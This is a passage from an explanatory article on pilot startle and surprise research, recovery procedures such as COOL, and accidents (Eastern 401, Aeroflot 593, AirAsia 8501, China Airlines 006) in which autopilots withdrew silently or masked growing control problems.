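The most carefully controlled of the stall experiments is *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, also from 2017, by Landman, Groen and colleagues. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flight hours, had a briefing on stall recovery and then practised recovering from eight upsets, repeating the last one until they got it right. The test followed immediately. Each pilot recovered from the same stall twice, and half had the surprise version first.

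In the announced version, the researchers told the pilots that they would stall as they passed a landmark. In the surprise version, the researchers told them that a new part of the experiment, on illusions of pitch and bank, had begun. Shortly before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttle levers. While the pilot was looking down, the simulator trimmed the aircraft nose-up and produced a tailwind that reduced airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

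The researchers checked four parts of the standard recovery in the recorded data.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who met the criterion when expecting the stall | When surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the autothrottle before using the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Put lowering the nose before levelling the wings | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, and for long enough, to avoid another stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
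| Used nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the twenty pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of that delay must be due to the pilots looking away from the instruments. A pilot could fail the second criterion by lowering the nose and rolling hard at the same time, so failing it didn't necessarily mean the pilot had pulled up. All twenty recovered the aircraft, and none came near a critical safety limit.

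Ratings of surprise on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 1.4 to 8.4, so the deception worked. Startle ratings also rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not increase significantly, and the pilots' heart rate went up by about 14 beats a minute in both versions. This fits the idea that the pilots' main problem was having the wrong frame. One of them said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". But the higher startle ratings and a larger rise in skin conductance mean the experiment did not completely isolate surprise. Many pilots also missed criteria when they knew the stall was coming. The researchers acknowledge that more thorough training might have made them less vulnerable to surprise.

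### Measuring startle and surprise separately

Chen and colleagues tried to produce startle and surprise separately and measured how each affected pilots' thinking. The 26 pilots, whose experience ranged from 280 to 25,500 hours, each flew a light twin-engined aircraft alone through eight scenarios. Around the time of each event, a voice in the headset read out a digit every 2.5 seconds, and the pilot had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Pilots presumably had less mental capacity to spare the more their clicks slowed from a baseline measured on the runway. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise on questionnaires scored from 1 to 5.

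| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Slowdown (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engine fails after take-off | 2.76 | 4.01 | 0.46 |
| One wing flap fails to extend | 2.63 | 4.22 | 0.33 |
| Cargo slides back and the nose pitches up | 2.58 | 4.09 | 0.33 |
| A bird strike sets off a false stall alarm | 2.85 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| The main display goes black | 2.07 | 3.94 | 0.17 |
| Lightning strikes at night | 3.28 | 3.44 | 0.12 |
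| Normal take-off | 1.17 | 1.91 | 0.13 |
| Normal landing | 1.29 | 1.82 | 0.09 |

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the slowdown of each pilot $i$ in each scenario $j$:

$$\Delta RT_{ij} = 0.065 + 0.049\,\text{Startle}_{ij} + 0.002\,\text{Surprise}_{ij} + s_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta RT$ is the slowdown in seconds, $s_j$ is the effect of the scenario compared with a normal take-off, $u_i$ is the pilot's general tendency to slow down and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the unexplained remainder. With scenario and pilot held constant, each extra point on the startle rating was associated with responses about 49 milliseconds slower (95% interval roughly 15 to 83). Surprise had no detectable effect. Neither rating was significantly related to answer accuracy.

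Startle had a small effect on response time. Responses were about 0.2 seconds slower at the top of the startle scale than at the bottom, while the engine failure added 0.26 seconds beyond any effect of startle or surprise. The lightning strike was the most startling event, and pilots responded much more slowly to the first digit after it, but they recovered quickly and on average were no slower than during a normal take-off. In the three scenarios that required pilots to correct the aircraft's movements, the slowdown lasted for all 28 seconds of measurement. A similar pattern followed the false stall alarm, which kept sounding. Controlling the aircraft seems to have taken up more of the pilots' capacity than being startled did.

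Surprise may still be harmful. Responses tended to be slower in the more surprising of the eight scenarios (a correlation of 0.72), but eight data points are very few, and the more surprising scenarios also tended to involve more manual work. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to require much reframing. The digit task measures spare capacity, so a pilot confidently acting on a wrong frame might still answer quickly.

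### Mixed results and the limits of simulators

Chen and colleagues cite Duchevet and colleagues (2025), who also found that startle disrupted performance while surprise had no separate effect. Deniel and colleagues (2024) found brief impairments after startle. Schwartz and colleagues (2025), whose participants had only one task, found no impairment, and even a slight improvement when mental load was high. Chen and colleagues argue that people can quickly compensate for a startle in a quiet, safe laboratory, but not in a complex and dangerous situation. Their own simulator posed no danger either, so its more demanding task is probably a better explanation for the different results.

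Relying on self-reports is another weakness. Pilots who have just struggled with a scenario may remember it as more startling than it was, so poor performance could raise the startle rating. One item on the startle questionnaire asks whether the event immediately caused stress or frustration, which an aircraft that is hard to handle could cause without startling anyone. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that startle slowed the pilots down. Some researchers are looking for bodily measures, as in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025). But heart rate alone is not enough, because it rose equally in both conditions of the stall experiment.

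Pilots are hard to surprise in a simulator. Landman points out that nobody enters one expecting an uneventful flight, and that ethical rules require researchers to warn participants about unpleasant experiences. The same surprise also works only once on each pilot, so researchers get few measurements per pilot, and chance has a large influence on those measurements. Researchers try to compensate for the pilots' alertness with distractions and several failures at once, which makes some scenarios rather contrived.

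The experiments also leave out much of what makes a handback difficult. In the stall experiment and in Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the pilots were already flying by hand. They had not spent hours watching an autopilot, and they had no colleague to help or confuse them. A real emergency would probably startle them more. But a crew in cruise often has more time and height than a pilot in a light aircraft at 1,000 feet.

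### Does "startle" explain an accident?

Investigators who see an abrupt and wrong control input after an alarm may infer that the pilot was startled. If they then say that startle caused the input, the explanation is circular. Startle can also seem to explain almost anything a pilot does after an alarm, including pulling or pushing on the controls and freezing. Once investigators attribute an input to startle, they tend to stop looking for other causes, such as a confusing display or inadequate training, which may have contributed more.

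Landman's project began in 2015 under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew", on the assumption that startle was the main problem and that exposing pilots to it might be the solution. She came to attribute pilots' confusion in unexpected events to a mismatch between their frame and the situation, and not necessarily to overwhelming stress.

Two of her experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, support this. She misled people who were not pilots about which way their aircraft was banked, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon. The false expectation led them to misread the instrument and roll the wrong way. She argues that they did this too quickly for startle or surprise to have overwhelmed them and caused the error. An investigator who saw only the recorded control inputs might easily have attributed the same errors to startle.

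Startle can be a proper explanation if investigators treat it as a claim that evidence could disprove. It requires a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, and its effects follow a rough timetable. A jerk of the controls within a second or two of a loud bang fits well, but a wrong input that continues for minutes, or that follows a slow drift of an instrument, needs another explanation. The experiments of Martin and of Landman also show that unexpectedness and noise change what pilots do when the flying task stays the same, so "startle and surprise" describes something real. By this standard, the BEA had good reason to link startle to the first inputs on flight 447, and was right to look for other reasons why the pilot kept pulling back.

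The remedy depends on whether the problem is startle or reframing. Relaxation or repeated exposure might help with startle, although people who get used to a startling stimulus react strongly again after a period without it. If the problem is reframing, pilots need practice at working out what is going on.

### Unpredictable and varied training

Regulators acted before there was much evidence on training. The FAA encourages instructors to "be inventive and introduce various ploys" to startle or surprise pilots in the simulator. The usual airline programme leaves little room for this. Landman puts recurrent training at about 16 simulator hours a year, half of them for tests that must be standardised, and pilots tell each other what the exercises contain.

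She tested the inexpensive change of making existing exercises less predictable. Twenty airline pilots each spent about half an hour practising flying a light twin-engined aircraft with an engine or rudder failure. Ten of them knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each exercise under the same conditions. The other ten got the same types of failure in mixed order, with varying wind and timing, and learned the details only after the first attempt.

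All the pilots then flew a circuit with a combination of problems that none of them had practised landing with. One engine lost much of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below a certain speed, the pilot could no longer hold the aircraft straight against the uneven thrust, and adding power made this worse.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
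| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Average rating of how easy the events were to understand (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

The difference is large for such a small change. The varied group seems to have learned how thrust, speed and control depend on each other, so they could work out a landing nobody had taught them. Faster diagnosis alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to name the failures.

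Another test used a failure unrelated to the practice, in which the airspeed indicator drifted away from the true speed by one knot every second. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the other group took 136, which is not a significant difference. Landman had not expected a difference, because she included the test to check that the groups were otherwise similar. Still, varied practice with engines did not noticeably make pilots better at handling surprises in general, and even alert pilots needed about two minutes to recognise a false airspeed. The main test also came shortly after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts.

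### Procedures for pausing and observing

Because no one can practise every failure, several airlines and researchers have looked for a procedure that pilots can use in any of them. Airlines already had decision-making checklists, but these start with diagnosing the problem, which a startled pilot may be unable to do. The newer procedures, such as "reset, observe, confirm" and "breathe, analyse, decide", begin by calming the pilot.

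A 2018 report on startle effect management by Field and colleagues, for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers a method called "unload, roll, power". Pilots who tried it in a three-hour training session rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average, and they gathered more information in the simulator scenario at the end. Landman notes, though, that the pilots were not asked to aim for the best decisions or a good outcome, so the study couldn't show whether they handled the emergency any better.

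Landman therefore designed a similar procedure and tested it against a control group. It has four steps, with the acronym COOL:

- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe:** call out pitch, speed, bank, altitude and vertical speed, and anything unusual.
- **Outline:** say what the problem seems to be.
- **Lead:** state a plan and carry it out.

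Twelve airline pilots learned the COOL procedure and practised it in the simulator. Twelve others had the same theory lesson on startle and surprise and flew the same training scenarios without the procedure. Both groups then flew four scenarios with surprising failures, and Landman scored them on immediate control of the aircraft, diagnosis and later decisions.

| What the pilot did | With COOL | Without COOL |
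|---|---|---|
| Kept the bank within 40 degrees when one flap failed to extend | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Kept a safe speed afterwards | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Recovered within 10 seconds after shifting cargo forced the nose up too far | 4 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| Avoided extending the faulty flaps further | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Flew higher after the cargo shift, for safety | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Avoided a second upset when selecting flaps | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

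The pilots with COOL made significantly better decisions later in the flight, meeting a median of 50% of the criteria compared with 40% for those without it. Their immediate control of the aircraft was significantly worse, at 60% compared with 80%. Diagnosis was no better, and none of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved. The procedure didn't measurably calm them. Anxiety and mental effort were somewhat higher in the COOL group, but not statistically significantly so.

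The main danger is that pilots start the procedure too early. Landman had told them that flying the aircraft always came first, and they all understood this. Yet of the eight pilots with usable recordings whose aircraft pitched up too far in the cargo scenario, five began calling out instrument readings before they had recovered. One took a breath, reported that the pitch was still increasing past 30 degrees, and then reported bank and altitude before thinking of reducing power.

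Early use of COOL does not fully explain the COOL group's worse performance. In the flap scenario, the group did worse even though none of the pilots with usable recordings started the observation step before correcting the bank. Having a procedure in mind may be distracting, or the difference may partly be chance, since each group had only twelve pilots. The experiment may also have encouraged early use, because the pilots knew that the researchers wanted to see the procedure. The pilots gave COOL a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5 in the cargo scenario, where it interfered most, and 4 in the flap scenario.

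An airline tried an even simpler method in its regular training. It told pilots who felt overwhelmed to turn their head slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. The movement was meant to prevent hasty action, give them an overview and involve the other pilot. Very few used it in the simulator scenario that followed, and most had a low opinion of it. They had received less explanation and practice than the COOL group, so the trial is weak evidence on whether the movement itself would have helped.

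The pilots who used COOL considered its first two steps the core and suggested shortening it by dropping the last two, calling out fewer readings, or saying "speed is low" instead of giving a number. In a crew of two, the pilot monitoring could do the observing while the other flies. Landman mainly recommends more practice at recognising when to start COOL, because a pilot has to stop an upset before taking time to breathe and look around.

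## Automation withdrawn without the crew grasping it

A procedure for calming down and observing helps only pilots who know something has gone wrong. On Eastern Air Lines 401 and Aeroflot 593, one autopilot function stopped while the others continued, and the crews believed the autopilot was still fully engaged. On Indonesia AirAsia 8501, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected together, with an alert. The pilots still took nine seconds to react, and their inputs suggest they did not understand the aircraft's state.

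### Eastern Air Lines 401

Late on 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York was about to land at Miami when the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. Both bulbs in the light had burned out, and the aircraft had no other fault. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Six minutes later the aircraft flew into the swamp, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

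The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973). In its basic mode, control wheel steering, the L-1011's autopilot held the aircraft's attitude, which a pilot could change with a light force on the wheel. The crew could also add altitude hold. If a pilot then pushed or pulled the wheel with 15 pounds of force (about 7 kilograms), altitude hold released and the autopilot went back to holding attitude.

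This release made no sound, the lever that engaged the autopilot did not move, and no disconnection warning appeared. The crew could detect the change only by noticing that a light below the windscreen had gone out or that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a panel in front of each pilot.

Four minutes and 48 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered a slight downward acceleration of 0.04 g. At that moment the captain was telling the flight engineer to go below and look at the nose wheel. He may have leaned on the control column as he turned to speak, though the NTSB said only that this was conceivable. Investigators had better evidence about the autopilot's mode. They compared the recorded control movements with tests and concluded that the autopilot was in control wheel steering in pitch from then until impact.

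The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a short retrospective on the accident, describes an inadvertent autopilot disconnection that the crew did not notice. This is slightly misleading, because the autopilot remained on and was still steering. When air traffic control asked for a new heading, the first officer selected it and the aircraft turned, which gave any pilot who saw it some reason to think the autopilot was working.

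#### From a power reduction to a descent

The aircraft lost about 100 feet at first, and 30 seconds passed before a nose-up input stopped the loss. It did not begin its final descent until more than two minutes after the altitude hold had probably released, when someone reduced engine power. The NTSB thought that one or both pilots had done this deliberately because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. With altitude hold on, that would have been a sensible correction. The forces along the flight path obey

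$$\frac{T-D}{W} = \sin\gamma + \frac{1}{g}\frac{dV}{dt}$$

where $T$ is thrust, $D$ drag, $W$ weight, $\gamma$ the angle of climb, $V$ the speed and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Altitude hold keeps $\gamma$ at zero by adjusting the pitch, so a shortage of thrust slows the aircraft down. If the autopilot holds only the attitude, much of the shortage can turn into a descent instead. At 180 knots, a steady shortage equal to 3% of the aircraft's weight produces a descent of about 550 feet a minute.

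The crew knew little about flying in control wheel steering mode, which Eastern did not allow its pilots to use in service. The NTSB found that the crew did not realise how small a force would change the aircraft's attitude.

The only cockpit alert before the last seconds was a half-second musical chord, which sounded 94 seconds before impact, when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet below the selected altitude. An amber light should have flashed as well, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not work below 2,500 feet. The captain and first officer were discussing how to refit the lens of the landing-gear light, and neither mentioned the chord.

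An air traffic controller then saw an altitude of 900 feet on his screen. His equipment sometimes showed false altitudes for a few radar sweeps, so he only asked how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back to the airport. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments, and the altimeters would have shown the descent to anyone who looked. The board also recommended making the amber light flash at low altitude. That might have been enough, because a flashing light gives a distracted pilot more than one chance to notice it. A separate sound when altitude hold released would have come more than three minutes earlier, before anyone touched the throttles. The long altitude alert on Air France 447 did not help its crew, but they were dealing with failed instruments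 and several other alarms, while the Eastern crew had a working aircraft and only needed to notice the descent.

### Aeroflot 593

On the night of 22 March 1994 (UTC), an Aeroflot Airbus A310 was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong with 75 people on board. One of the two captains was resting in the cabin. The other, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, let his 13-year-old daughter and then his 15-year-old son Eldar sit in his seat while he stood behind it. The co-pilot, Igor Piskarev, was in the right-hand seat, which he had slid almost all the way back.

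Kudrinsky let each child hold the control wheel and "fly" while he turned the autopilot's heading knob. His daughter barely pressed on the wheel. His son, Eldar, asked whether he could turn it, and Kudrinsky said yes. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308, registration F-OGQS* (1994) uses the flight recorders, simulations and a test flight to reconstruct what happened next.

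The autopilot moved the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, through a clutch that released if someone held the wheel against the autopilot hard enough. At 17:55:25 the aircraft was banked 15 degrees to the right, and the autopilot was reducing the bank to return to course. Eldar and Piskarev were both holding their wheels slightly to the right. Their combined force reached 11 to 13 kilograms, and over the next four seconds the clutch disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons.

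The A310 had no light or sound to warn of this. The autopilot stayed on, and the displays kept showing the mode the crew had selected. Piskarev might have felt the change if he had been the only one holding a wheel. With the force divided between two people, he could easily attribute any change to the boy.

| Time (UTC) | Bank to the right | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17:55:25–29 | 15° | The clutch disconnects the autopilot from the ailerons. |
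| 17:55:36 | 20° | Eldar asks, "Why is it turning?" |
| 17:55:45 | between 20° and 45° | An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggests that the aircraft is turning into a holding area, and Piskarev agrees. |
| 17:55:49 | 45° | The bank passes the operating limit. |
| 17:55:52 | over 50° | The aircraft begins to shake as the wing nears a stall. |
| 17:55:54 | 63° | Piskarev turns his wheel to the left. |
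| 17:56:11 | about 80–90° | The rest of the autopilot disconnects, with an alarm. |
| 17:58:01 | – | The aircraft hits the ground. |

At first the aircraft rolled at no more than about one degree a second, too slowly for anyone on board to feel. The theory about a holding area, where aircraft circle while they wait, gave the pilots a plausible reason for the autopilot to start a turn. They may also have seen false course lines in the shape of an arc or circle on the navigation display, which would have supported the theory. The display drew such lines in the later test flight and on other Aeroflot A310s.

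#### Why a partial withdrawal was worse than a full one

The autopilot was still holding altitude, which hid the problem and then made it worse. To stay level in a turn, a wing has to produce more lift than the aircraft's weight. The required load factor is

$$n = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the bank angle. It is 1.04 at 15 degrees of bank, 1.41 at 45 degrees and 1.56 at 50. As the bank grew, the autopilot raised the angle of attack to supply this lift, while the autothrust added power to keep the speed up. The recorder showed 1.6 g just beyond 50 degrees, almost exactly what the formula predicts. By then the wing was so close to a stall that the aircraft pitched up further by itself, and the angle of attack went from 4.5 to 10 degrees in two seconds.

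If the whole autopilot had disconnected at 15 degrees of bank, an alarm would have sounded. With nothing pulling the nose up automatically, the aircraft would probably have started to lose height, giving the pilots another sign that nobody was flying it. Instead, the altitude stayed nearly constant until the bank passed 45 degrees.

Piskarev's first correction came too late to stop the roll. Eldar was still holding the left wheel near its centre, perhaps because his father had just shouted "Hold the column". Investigators doubted that his grip made a decisive difference at such a high angle of attack. Piskarev needed to disconnect the autopilot, which was still applying nose-up elevator, and push the nose down before rolling level. The autopilot disconnected in pitch only when the force on the column exceeded 15 kilograms.

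The alarms at that point were also harmful, because warnings about altitude and autopilot disconnection had priority over the stall warning, which started five seconds late and lasted only four seconds. The aircraft dived, and the crew pulled out at more than 4.6 g, beyond its structural limit. They kept pulling until it lost almost all its speed and entered a spin. They had nearly recovered from the spin when they ran out of height.

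The Russian Ministry of Transport's list of causes began with Kudrinsky's decision to let his son fly. The ministry also listed the missing warning and noted that the pilots may never have learned that the clutch could disconnect the ailerons alone. Their manual included an instruction not to work against the autopilot, but gave the force needed to release it as 15 to 17 kilograms, well above the true figure.

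The report recommended measures to stop the autopilot from dropping aileron control without warning. An alarm when the clutch disengaged would have sounded about 20 seconds before the bank reached 45 degrees. Piskarev acted roughly six seconds after the aircraft passed that limit, and investigators thought the same delay would have been short enough if it had started at 40 degrees or less. A loud bank-angle warning might therefore have worked too, but a clutch alarm gives pilots more time and shows them what has stopped working.

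### Indonesia AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people on board. Its rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed, failed four times in under 15 minutes. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traces the fault to a cracked solder joint. The aircraft's maintenance records listed 23 related faults from the previous year, and staff had dealt with most of them by resetting a computer.

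Two flight augmentation computers control the limiter, along with other electrical functions of the rudder. The procedure shown on the cockpit screen was to switch them off and on again with a button, one at a time. The crew did this after each of the first three failures. After the fourth, the recorder stored a different pattern, similar to one from three days earlier, when maintenance staff had pulled the computers' circuit breakers on the ground. The same captain had been there that day and had asked the engineer whether he could do the reset himself. The engineer had said he could whenever the instruction appeared on the screen. The KNKT inferred from the recorded pattern that the crew had interrupted the computers' power in flight.

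The first computer lost power and got it back 12 seconds later. Five seconds after that, a caution indicated that both computers had failed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the control law degraded. The rudder moved 2 degrees to the left, and the aircraft began to roll left.

The first officer, who was the pilot flying, did not move his sidestick until nine seconds after the disconnection. By then the aircraft had rolled to a bank of about 54 degrees, at an average of some 6 degrees a second. His delay was more than twice the average for surprised pilots in the simulator experiment on stalls. The AirAsia pilots almost certainly felt such a fast roll, so they may have been slow to respond because they were busy with the computers or expected the aircraft to right itself when the power returned.

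In normal law, the computers would have reduced the bank. If the pilot releases the stick in a bank steeper than 33 degrees, they bring the aircraft back to 33. The degraded law lacks this protection and offers only a gentle nose-down tendency and the voice warning against a stall. The second computer had power again after ten seconds, but the autopilot and autothrust stayed off and the control law did not return to normal.

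Air France 447 would have stayed nearly level if its pilots had left the stick alone. On AirAsia 8501, the displaced rudder caused a roll that the pilots had to correct promptly.

The first officer pulled the stick back and then steered right, which reduced the bank to 9 degrees. Two seconds later he moved the stick fully left, and the aircraft rolled back to 53 degrees. He kept pulling back for most of the remaining flight. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet a minute, stalled, peaked at 38,500 feet and then fell for almost three minutes into the sea, killing everyone on board.

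After the automation handed over control, the pilots also did not settle which of them was flying. The captain made two brief inputs, then a continuous one starting 45 seconds after the disconnection. The two sidesticks on an A320 are not linked mechanically, and the computers add their signals together. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, the combined command is half back. A pilot can cut out the other stick by holding down a button, but must hold it for more than 40 seconds to make the takeover last. The captain held his for two seconds and later for five.

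The most direct remedy was to repair the solder joint. The most effective design change would probably have been a rudder that stayed centred when its computers lost power, because that would have removed the cause of the roll. Preventing pilots from pulling the breakers in flight would be riskier, since cutting the power may be the only way to stop an electrical fire. The caution could also have begun with the consequences, such as "fly manually, no bank protection", instead of the names of two computers, but this would have helped only if the pilots had read it within a few seconds.

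### Letting pilots overpower the autopilot

The four questions about a handback have these answers in the three accidents:

| Question | Eastern 401 | Aeroflot 593 | AirAsia 8501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an alert announce it? | No. A light and the letters "ALT" went out. | No. The displays did not change. | Yes, with a chime, a caution light and a message. |
| How much warning came first? | None | None | None, although the crew had probably cut the power themselves. |
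| What state was the aircraft in? | Level at 2,000 feet, at night | In a 15-degree bank, with two people holding the wheels | In level cruise, with the rudder off centre and a degraded control law |
| Did the crew learn why? | No | No | The message named the computers, but the crew may not have connected them with the roll. |

The releases on the L-1011 and the A310 came from a safety feature. A faulty autopilot can drive the controls the wrong way, and the pilot needs to be able to overpower it immediately, without looking for a switch. Lockheed therefore limited the force its autopilot could apply. Airbus described the A310's override as a safety mechanism outside normal operation. But the feature responds the same way whether a pilot is fighting a fault, a pilot has leaned on the column, or a child is holding the wheel still.

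A higher threshold prevents some accidental releases but makes an emergency harder to handle. The two autopilots on the Eastern aircraft had thresholds of 15 and 20 pounds, and five months before the accident Lockheed had issued an optional modification to lower the higher one to 15. The mismatch could also mislead a crew. With the first autopilot engaged, a force between the two values would have cleared "ALT" from the captain's panel but left it showing on the first officer's. The NTSB believed that the crew was using the second autopilot, which ruled this out as an explanation.

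A somewhat higher force threshold would not have been a reliable remedy on the A310 either, because its threshold was already around the 25 pounds that the FAA considers suitable on some aircraft. Ignoring very short forces would filter out a bump, but two people held the A310's wheels for many seconds.

Another solution is to make the autopilot easy to override and have any override disconnect it completely. On the A320, a force of about 5 kilograms in pitch, or somewhat less in roll, unlocks the sidestick and disconnects the whole autopilot. However, an accidental push also removes every autopilot function at once, and the crew then has to fly by hand unnecessarily. This design would also rule out modes such as control wheel steering, in which the pilot and the autopilot share the controls.

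If a system can lose one function and keep the rest, its display should show what each function is doing. The A310's display showed the mode the crew had selected, whether or not the autopilot was still connected to the ailerons. International guidance quoted by the Russian Ministry of Transport advised showing separately when a mode is armed and when it is in operation. Such a display would be just as useful for a learned system that performs several tasks. However, none of these aircraft had such a system, and the accidents do not show how often one would drop a task without notice.

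## Autopilots that hid a growing problem until they let go

A display can correctly show that every autopilot function is on without showing how much correction the autopilot is applying. As ice builds up on one wing, or after an engine fails on one side, an autopilot keeping the wings level turns the ailerons further and further. The pilots see a steady aircraft while the autopilot uses up its remaining control travel. Accident investigators call this masking. The aircraft is by then badly out of trim and responds to the whole imbalance at once if the autopilot disconnects.

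### A worked example

Suppose ice is forming on the right wing of a small airliner. All the numbers in this example are invented. The ice produces a rolling moment, a twisting effect about the aircraft's long axis, that grows by 6,000 newton-metres every minute. The autopilot can produce at most 60,000 newton-metres in the opposite direction. The roll rate $p$ follows

$$I\,\frac{dp}{dt} = M_{\text{ice}} - M_{\text{ap}} - B\,p$$

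where $M_{\text{ice}}$ is the moment from the ice and $M_{\text{ap}}$ the moment from the autopilot. $I$ is the aircraft's inertia in roll (300,000 kg m²), and $B$ measures how strongly the air resists rolling (300,000 newton-metres for each radian per second). While the two moments are equal, the wings stay level. When the autopilot disconnects, $M_{\text{ap}}$ drops to zero, and within a few seconds the aircraft is rolling at a steady rate of $M_{\text{ice}}/B$.

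| Minutes of icing | Moment from the ice (newton-metres) | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank before disconnection | Bank 5 seconds after disconnection, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 10% | 0° | 5° |
| 5 | 30,000 | 50% | 0° | 23° |
| 9 | 54,000 | 90% | 0° | 41° |
| 10 | 60,000 | 100% | 0° | 46° |

The attitude display shows level wings in both the first minute and the tenth. Five seconds is also little time to react, since the surprised pilots in the stall experiment needed about four.

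If the autopilot stays on after reaching its limit, the aircraft rolls only under the excess moment that the autopilot cannot counter. After eleven minutes of icing, that excess is 6,000 newton-metres and the aircraft rolls at about one degree a second, which people on board may not feel. If the autopilot disconnects then, the aircraft soon rolls eleven times as fast.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles. Its speed was fluctuating in turbulence, so the automation reduced thrust and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the outermost engine on the right did not, and it flamed out about a minute and a half later. It had also lost thrust on two earlier flights, whose crews restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on.

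The stronger thrust on the left turned the nose right, which made the aircraft roll right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers (panels on top of the wing that reduce lift), so it turned the control wheel left. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the recorded values.

| Time (Pacific) | Speed (knots) | Control wheel | Bank |
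|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 250 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 243 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | – | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | – | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 225 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 221 | 20° left, returning to centre | 64° right |

The captain was watching the airspeed fall. At about 10:14:30 he changed the autopilot's mode so that he could lower the nose, and at 10:14:50 he disengaged the autopilot to lower it faster. The control wheel returned to centre within three or four seconds, then moved as far as 59 degrees to the right, the direction in which the aircraft was already rolling. The aircraft rolled onto its back with its nose almost 70 degrees below the horizon, and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds.

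Both pilots became disoriented in cloud and thought their attitude displays had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. Forces of up to 5 g had bent the wings, and large parts of the tail had broken off. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft landed at San Francisco.

The autopilot reached its control limit long before the aircraft did. The captain later turned the wheel 57 degrees to the left, and nobody had touched the rudder before the upset, so a pilot who took over at 10:13:43 and used the rudder should have had plenty of control left. The autopilot's correction also made the situation worse, because steering against the roll without rudder made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. Aerodynamic forces vary with the square of the speed, so the ailerons were about 22% less effective at 221 knots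 than at 250.

#### What the captain could have noticed

Until 10:13:58, the attitude display showed level wings or a slight bank to the left. By 10:14:00, the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. According to the NTSB, the only signs of the worsening control problem were the falling airspeed and the position of the control wheel. The wheel was right in front of the captain, but pilots do not regularly check it, and his hands were not on it.

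For 52 seconds after 10:13:58, the attitude display, next to the airspeed indicator, showed an increasing bank to the right, but the captain did not notice how steep it had become. The NTSB blamed distraction and over-reliance on an autopilot that had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Masking explains the first part of the sequence well, but in the last minute the captain missed a bank that was plainly visible on the display.

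The NTSB also considered fatigue, since it was 2:14 in the morning in Taipei, several hours after the captain's usual bedtime. It concluded that he had been alert to the situation and that fatigue had not impaired him. That conclusion is not entirely convincing, because a tired pilot might also fix his attention on a single instrument.

In Boeing's training manual, the procedure for an engine failure with the autopilot on was to add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disengage the autopilot, with a firm hold on the controls. The wheel's position showed how much correction the autopilot was supplying, and the rudder trim replaced that correction before the pilot took control. The captain had learned to disengage the autopilot early, but he left it on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine first failed to respond.

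### American Eagle 4184

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 flying as American Eagle flight 4184 was holding in icing conditions, waiting to approach Chicago. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the autopilot was flying a descent to 8,000 feet when the aircraft rolled without any command. It crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, at 15:59 local time, killing all 68 people on board.

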